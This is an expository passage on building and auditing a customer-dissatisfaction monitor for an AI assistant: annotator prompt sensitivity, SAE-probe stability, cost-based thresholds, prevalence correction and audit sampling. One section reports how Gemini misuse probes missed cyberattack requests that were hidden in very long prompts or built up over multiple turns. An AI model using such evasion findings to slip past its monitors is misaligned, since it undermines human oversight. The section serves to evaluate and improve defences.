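Even at temperature 0, a model's labels can change when the prompt is reworded. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used them to have two models sort 500 questions by the kind of answer each question called for. Across the prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did worst with a conversational prompt ("If someone asks the following question…") and best with one that told it to examine the question's meaning. Labels varied less when the task was to judge the truth of political claims.

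*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made no significant difference. Earlier work reviewed in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) indicates that the order of the options and the names of the labels can also affect the results. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of the two replies on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, although he cautions that this may partly reflect a preference for replies from its own model family.

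Across six concepts and three models, Mamaev and colleagues found that a harmless paraphrase of the prompt changed 1.4–22.2% of labels, while a competing definition changed 2.9–61.0%. The 22.2% came entirely from Sonnet's batches. On assassinations, rewording the prompt changed 12.1% of Sonnet's labels, no more than running the same prompt again. Before attributing a change in labels to new wording, a company should check how many labels change when it reruns the original prompt.

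The lowest figure, 1.4%, was for hate speech. But the models found hate speech in at most 3.3% of the texts under any definition, so changing 1.4% of all labels could affect a large share of the positive ones.

Clearer instructions reduce the problem. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the three human coders. Agreement rose among people, and between people and models, when the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions. They suggest sending the texts on which models disagree to human reviewers, who can improve the instructions. For a dissatisfaction monitor, the disputed texts would probably include many like "SHORTER".

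All these experiments changed the instructions rather than the text being labeled, so they don't show how an annotator would label the same complaint if a customer phrased it differently.

### Updating the annotator

A company that uses a provider's model as its annotator may have to change versions when the provider retires the old one. The closest available test of such a change is Yagubyan's comparison of GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-4.1-mini. The two models chose the same reply on 22 of 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51, but the test was small and involved close calls. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) tested a well-defined technical task, sorting laboratory tests by format, and found a kappa above 0.9 between every pair of seven models on its main set of 1,097 records. Agreement on dissatisfaction labels is probably somewhere between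 these results, and a precise definition should bring it closer to the laboratory-test result.

An update can distort a chart more than random variation does, because its errors can all be in the same direction. If the old version flags 5.0% of conversations and the new one flags 6.0% of the same conversations, dissatisfaction will appear to rise by a fifth on the day of the switch. The company can measure this jump by labelling 2,000 stored conversations with both versions, for about $34 at the frontier model's price.

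### Running a frozen probe twice

If the sidecar, the SAE and the classifier all stay the same, a probe produces nearly the same score each time it runs on the same text, because it doesn't generate an answer by randomly sampling tokens.

The classifier's score can vary slightly between runs because computers round numbers, and the rounding can differ with the hardware or with how many conversations the GPU processes together. Suppose rounding moves the parcel chat's logit from 1.40 to 1.41. Its score rises by less than 0.002, which changes the label only if the score was just below the threshold. The SAE can enlarge such differences slightly, because a weak feature may switch between zero and a small positive value. An annotator has the same rounding errors, but they can change a word in its reasoning, and that one word can change the reasoning that follows.

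Length and chunking matter more. Later text can't change the activations on earlier tokens, so with maximum pooling a feature's value can only rise or stay the same as a chat grows. The classifier's score may still rise or fall, because features such as the one for "thanks" have negative weights. A company should therefore score every chat at the same point, such as after it ends. If it splits long chats into pieces, it should also use the same rule every time, because a token's activations depend on the text before it in the same piece.

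A raw-activation probe is just as repeatable, so this advantage doesn't come from sparse features. Using an SAE adds some instability.

### Retraining or replacing the SAE

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds.

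*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. It counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The 30% and 75% figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different models and sizes of SAE.

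Removing the unstable features did much less harm to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a far smaller number of stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. A probe that relies on them could change its score when a customer types "the order" in lower case, so they are poor choices for a monitor even if nobody retrains the SAE.

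If a probe used 16 typical features, about four would have no counterpart in a retrained SAE. The probe's labels might change less than the individual features, because the unstable features as a group covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE, though each SAE divided it differently. A newly fitted probe could combine the new features to recover similar information, but neither study tested classifiers. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling features from several training runs and keeping those that reappeared most often.

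Changing the size of the SAE can also change the features. A larger one may split "complaint" into separate features for complaints about deliveries, refunds and staff. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and others, in which features varied with SAE size, as evidence that no single list of features is the correct one.

Feature absorption makes labels inconsistent even within one frozen SAE, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature fires instead of two. In the earlier worked example, "rejects the last answer" contributed 2.0 to the parcel chat's logit, which totaled 1.4. If a narrower feature for refunds absorbed it, a chat in which the customer rejected an answer about a refund just as firmly could lose that 2.0 and score 0.35 instead of 0.80. Giving the refund feature its own weight prevents this only if the training data contain enough such complaints.

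### Keeping an SAE when the model changes

Whenever a company updates an assistant whose activations it reads, it would like to keep using the old SAE, and this can look safe on standard measures. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested a large update, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions.

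The SAEs still reconstructed the activations fairly well. Switching from general text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. New SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the old ones. Reconstruction worsened least for the Qwen models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

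Galichin and colleagues then compared the base and chat versions of each model on identical text. On roughly 13–17% of tokens, the two versions' activations clearly differed. The SAEs could still reconstruct these activations, but largely with different features. Of the features active in either version, only 10–50% were active in both. Each SAE used 100 features per token, so the two versions shared 18 to 67 of them.

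A probe's weights are tied to particular features, so an old probe could give wrong scores on the updated assistant even though the SAE still reconstructs the activations well. Galichin and colleagues didn't test classifiers, and a minor update would probably change less, but the company should still run the new assistant over its labelled conversations and refit the weights. It may then be able to keep the SAE.

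A frozen sidecar avoids the problem, but the text it reads can still change, because the updated assistant may write differently and prompt different reactions from customers.

### One standard for every customer

A monitor can give a conversation the same label every time it runs and still be more accurate for some groups of customers than for others. Suppose that 5% of customers are dissatisfied among both English and French speakers. A probe finds 80% of the English cases but only 50% of the French ones, because some of its features respond poorly to French, and it wrongly flags 4% of satisfied customers in both groups. It then flags 7.8% of English chats and 6.3% of French ones, so French speakers will appear more satisfied than English speakers every month, even though the two groups are equally satisfied.

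Annotators may have the same problem, but the studies of repeat agreement and prompt wording don't measure it. A company could translate a few hundred human-labelled chats and compare each chat's label or score in both languages. Translation keeps the complaint the same, but it can't reproduce how French customers would phrase it, so the company also needs labelled chats written by French customers.

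An annotator's standard can also depend on which assistant wrote the replies. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three commercial models grade 3,000 replies to people seeking emotional support or coaching, using the same prompt. On a five-point scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated replies from its own family almost a point higher than the other two models did. The three models barely agreed on how empathetic a reply was (0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa), but they agreed well (0.80) on the yes-or-no question of whether a user was in crisis. A company comparing two assistants should therefore avoid an annotator from the same family as either one. Asking about the customer's reaction instead of the reply's quality may also reduce the bias.

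### Repeatable mistakes and frozen annotators

A model can repeat its scores exactly and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated weakly with the average of nine people's ratings, at 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The nine people agreed with one another unusually closely, so human disagreement is unlikely to explain the gap.

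A probe can fail in the same way, for instance by repeating a bias in its training labels. If it gives a polite but dissatisfied customer a score of 0.17, it will give the same score every time, so running it again won't reveal the mistake. When an annotator's answers change between runs, they at least show which conversations are doubtful.

Annotator models also label consistently when they are frozen. Mamaev and colleagues ran two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, at temperature 0 and then again on a different computing platform. The models reproduced 99.25% and 98.88% of their labels, respectively, on four of the concepts. Keeman and Keeman, who built an open grading model, argue for fixed local models because commercial ones keep changing. A company that downloads an open model and fixes its prompt, software and settings gets most of the probe's stability over time, at a similar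 running cost if the model is small.

The probe still has one advantage, which is that it has no prompt an employee might later edit. The wording of the annotation prompt can still affect the probe through its training labels, but the company can reduce that effect at little cost by labelling the training conversations with several prompts. In Liu's tests, a majority vote over ten differently worded prompts cut the variation between results by 90% and raised accuracy by about 9%. At the frontier model's price, using ten prompts would cost about $420 for 5,000 training conversations, compared with $84,000 for a million conversations.

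## Setting the threshold and checking the monitor in use

The company has to choose how high a probe's score must be to flag a conversation. That choice depends on the base rate. Suppose 5% of conversations involve a dissatisfied user, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. In 1,000 conversations, it would flag, on average, 40 of the 50 with dissatisfied users and 47.5 of the other 950. Its precision would be 40 / 87.5, or about 46%.

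Now suppose an equally accurate monitor looks for something that happens in one conversation in 1,000, such as a threat to sue. Per 1,000 conversations, it flags 0.8 true cases and about 50 false ones, so its precision is 1.6%. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, likewise states that at a prevalence near one in 1,000, a classifier produces more false positives than true cases unless its false positive rate is almost zero.

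Ordinary AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such strict thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared monitors by their recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. They found recall at any single rate too noisy to rely on.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

If π is the base rate, c_miss the cost of a missed case and c_alarm the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per conversation is

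π × (1 − recall) × c_miss + (1 − π) × (false positive rate) × c_alarm

The company can calculate the expected cost at many thresholds and choose the cheapest. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this with SAE features from GPT-2 small for an imagined system that drafts customer service replies and sometimes addresses the wrong person. He assumed that a miss cost $50, a needless check by a senior agent cost $0.42, and 2% of drafts were wrong. Expected costs were lowest when the monitor flagged drafts with a feature strength above 15, at $8.96 per 1,000 drafts, compared with $1,000 without a monitor.

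The method is sound, but the example is artificial. Munigety assumed the costs and the error rate, and his test sentences all followed simple templates about one person giving another an object. GPT-2 nearly always completed them correctly, and he tested whether features recognised the recipient's name, not whether they caught wrong names. The saving also looks large because he compared the monitor with having no monitor. If an agent checked every draft instead, the needless checks would cost only about $412 per 1,000 drafts at his prices.

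Suppose each dissatisfied user the monitor misses costs $10 in lost business and each needless review costs $2. The table gives the total cost for 10,000 conversations at four made-up settings.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Cost if 5% are dissatisfied | Cost if 1% are dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 12% | $2,780 | $2,476 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | $1,950 | $1,190 |
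| High | 60% | 1% | $2,190 | $598 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.2% | $3,038 | $640 |
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | $5,000 | $1,000 |

At a base rate of 5%, the medium threshold costs the least. At 1%, it costs more than having no monitor, and the company should use the high threshold.

With the same costs, flagging a single conversation is worthwhile if its probability of dissatisfaction is above c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss), here 2/12 or 16.7%. But a probe's score may not be a true probability. Suppose the parcel chat scored 0.80 on a probe trained on data in which half the conversations showed dissatisfaction. In that data, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. In real traffic, where the odds of dissatisfaction start at 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, the same score means odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of 17.4%, which is just high enough to flag the chat.

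Deployed classifiers can also give misleading scores. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) studied Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Human annotators judged fewer than half of the comments it scored at 0.5 to be toxic. The company should use labelled conversations from its own traffic to check what each range of scores means.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, weighs errors differently when choosing thresholds. It gives the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the share of attacks missed. These weights apply to rates, not to numbers of requests, so a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms.

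### Correcting a measured rate

The monitor with 80% recall flags 8.75% of conversations when only 5% of users are dissatisfied. A company that knows the monitor's error rates can work backwards. The flagged share is made up of correct and false flags:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

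which here is (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It works for a frontier model's labels as well as a probe's.

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the estimates of the error rates. If the company measured the false positive rate on 400 satisfied conversations, the 5% estimate has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The corrected rate would be 2.3% if the true false positive rate were 7.1%, and 7.6% if it were 2.9%. Using 4,000 satisfied conversations would narrow the range for the corrected rate to roughly 4–6%, not counting uncertainty about recall.

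*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty through to the final figure. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of items, each pair taken from different reviews of the same scientific paper, as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers then redrew the papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. Reporting this range is better than reporting a single number, but the false positive rate is still uncertain, because 3 mistakes in 94 pairs are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

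According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction is unstable when the monitor is weak, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. If recall is 30% and the false positive rate is 20%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

The formula doesn't help if a monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) evaluated a language model that judged AI agents handling customers' transactions and found that it detected only about a fifth of the types of defect. Without human labels, a 0% defect rate reported by such a judge can't put an upper limit on the true rate.

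Pinterest has used a related system every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the company normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. The dissatisfaction monitor's false positive rate of 5% is more than half its measured rate of 8.75%, far above that level.

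### When the classifier changes and the users do not

The correction assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same as when the company measured them. Suppose the shop launches a product that leads to many harmless follow-up questions, and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 7%. The monitor now flags 10.65% of conversations. With the old error rates, the formula gives a dissatisfaction rate of 7.5%, although the true rate is still 5%. If recall instead fell from 80% to 60%, perhaps because more users typed "again" instead of complaining openly, the corrected rate would fall to 3.7%, and the company might wrongly conclude that dissatisfaction had fallen.

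Wu and Resnick used Perspective API to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. In May, the API began giving many comments much lower scores. Estimates based on the raw scores dropped at once, and so did estimates that assumed toxic and non-toxic comments each kept their usual distribution of scores. That is the same as assuming a constant recall and false positive rate.

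Another method gave steadier estimates. Wu and Resnick had crowd workers label about 1,150 comments from each platform and used the labels to estimate the probability that a comment with a given score was toxic. They did this separately for the old and new versions of the API, then averaged the probabilities for each week. The estimates rose slightly on two platforms and fell slightly on the third. These estimates are more believable because toxicity was unlikely to have changed sharply in the week of the update.

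But averaging probabilities can also hide a real change. In a simulation with a weak classifier, Wu and Resnick raised the true rate from 20% to 60%, and averaging estimated only 24%. The method that assumes constant error rates estimated the new rate correctly. When they instead simulated a change in which each score still implied the same probability of a positive, averaging was accurate, and assuming constant error rates gave 98% when the true rate was 33%. A stronger classifier made both methods much less sensitive to a wrong assumption.

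It isn't obvious which assumption suits dissatisfaction. Unhappy users usually feel that way before they write anything, which supports assuming constant error rates if they keep expressing themselves in the same way. But a change in the mix of topics could change the error rates. A company could calculate both estimates each month and, if they diverge, label new conversations to find out which is more accurate.

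### Long conversations

Error rates can also vary with prompt length. The Google study of cyberattack requests tested this by hiding harmful requests in whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probes used raw activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and, except where noted in the table, were not trained on prompts this long. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | False alarms on harmless multi-turn chats |
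|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention probe, highest sliding window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

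Averaging over such long prompts diluted the signal so much that the mean probe missed nearly every long attack. Taking the highest running average solved that problem but caused many false alarms. The plain attention probe missed 88% of the attacks. It raised no false alarms at the chosen threshold, although it has a reputation for them on long prompts. The researchers had set the thresholds on short prompts, and these results show that a threshold that works at one length can fail badly at another.

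Training on long prompts fixed most of this for the attention probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. The sliding-window probe did nearly as well on long prompts without that training. Neither probe did well on conversations that began harmlessly and turned malicious over several turns, even though the training data included synthetic examples of these. The prompted model missed about half as many of these conversations as the sliding-window probe, but raised more false alarms on harmless chats about security. The false alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from only 61 chats, which is too few for small differences between the rates to mean much.

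A support chat is thousands of times shorter than these prompts, so a 99% failure rate is unlikely. The multi-turn results are more worrying, because a user can also lose patience gradually. The company can test for both problems with conversations it has already labelled. It could add harmless exchanges before and after a complaint and check whether the monitor still flags the complaint. It should also measure recall separately on naturally long chats, since added text won't reproduce annoyance that builds slowly.

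### A routine for checking the monitor

Each month, the company should draw a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones, and label them without looking at the monitor's scores. If 5% of the users are dissatisfied, a sample of 1,000 would measure the false positive rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The sample would include only about 50 dissatisfied users, so the margin of error for recall would be about 11 points. Pooling three months would reduce that to about 6 points.

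Sampling more conversations with high scores finds more dissatisfied users for the same effort. The company must record each conversation's chance of selection and weight its result by the inverse of that chance. Suppose it labels one in 5 of the conversations just below the threshold and one in 40 of those with very low scores. Each missed user found in the first group then counts as 5 users, and each one found in the second counts as 40. At Pinterest, this kind of sampling raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. But in a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, favouring high scores too strongly made the estimates nearly three times less precise than favouring them moderately, because a few cases with very large weights dominated the total.

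A frontier model can label most of the audit sample, as long as people also label a random part of it. Pinterest checks its model against the majority vote of three people before launching a new measure. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly retests the model on fresh sets of expert labels. Checks like these would detect a judge with low recall, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, which would otherwise make the monitor look better than it is.

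The company should then split the results by language, length and topic. The SAE probes in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* did worse than ordinary probes when the language changed, but the gap was smaller when the inputs changed from single prompts to multi-turn chats. Wu and Resnick found that the same toxicity score meant a higher chance of toxicity on YouTube than on the other two platforms. Results for small groups will be imprecise until more examples are collected. With 20 dissatisfied French speakers, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

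To compare two groups, the company should measure error rates in each and correct each group's rate separately. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this to compare experimental conditions. It also finds that if each corrected rate could be off by five percentage points, only one of its three differences between conditions would be certain to keep its direction.

The company should test how the probe handles new products and new user habits before they affect the monthly figures. When Munigety replaced the names in his sentences with eight new ones, the strongest feature for each was one of three features outside his ten best. For the same reason, a probe that uses only features chosen on old products could miss complaints about a new one. The company could label a few hundred conversations from a trial launch and check whether the chosen features still respond. If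 it trained the probe on synthetic conversations, as Goodfire did for Rakuten, it also needs to check the probe on real ones.

#### When to retrain

The company should write down its rule for retraining before it sees any results. For example, it could investigate whenever the false positive rate exceeds 7% in one month or three-month recall falls below 70%. The cause might be a broken transcript format or a change in the annotation prompt, which retraining would not fix.

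If the monitor still ranks dissatisfied users above the others, a new threshold may be enough. In Munigety's tests, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 3% with new places and objects and to 4% with a new sentence structure, but the AUROC stayed at 1.00. If the ranking has worsened, the company should retrain the monitor with newly labelled conversations, including some that it missed, because flagged conversations alone contain no examples of those. The company should keep some of the newly labelled conversations out of training and use them to test the retrained monitor.

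Before switching, the company should compare both versions on stored conversations, as it would with a new annotator, and recalculate earlier months' results with the new version. Dobi and colleagues describe a similar check when Pinterest updates the model that guides its sampling. When an alert reports a sudden rise, their system labels the same items again, and experts review those that affect the estimate most before anyone accepts the rise as real.

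### Decisions about groups and decisions about people

Scores can support decisions about trends if regular audits show that the error rates are stable or let the company correct for changes in them. Scores can also help choose conversations for review. With a precision of 46%, a reviewer finds about nine times as many dissatisfied users in flagged conversations as in the same number of random ones, and a false flag takes only a few minutes to review.

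More than half of the flagged users aren't dissatisfied, so a person should read the conversation before the company labels someone a "difficult customer", refuses a refund or restricts an account, even if a frontier model has already narrowed the list. False flags also add up over a customer's conversations, just as they do over the turns of one chat. If the errors are independent, a satisfied customer with 20 conversations has a 64% chance of at least one false flag.

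*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) notes that deleting posts without human review requires very high confidence from the classifier, and suggests tracking how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. Pinterest never uses the labels from which it estimates rates to act against a user or a post. For a shop, the risk depends on the action. The shop could automatically ask a flagged customer whether the problem is solved, since asking by mistake does little harm.

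Audits also create records that need protection. Dobi and colleagues say that Pinterest labels content without using users' identities, restricts access to the samples and labels, and limits how long it keeps them. Customer chats are more sensitive, because the text itself may contain names, addresses or health problems. Stored activations need the same protection as the transcripts, because probes can recover information about the text from them. SAE features can also reveal sensitive information, for example if one is labelled "mentions an illness". The company can avoid storing activations or features by keeping only the final score and the version of the monitor. When it needs to retrain, it can recompute the activations from any transcripts it still holds.
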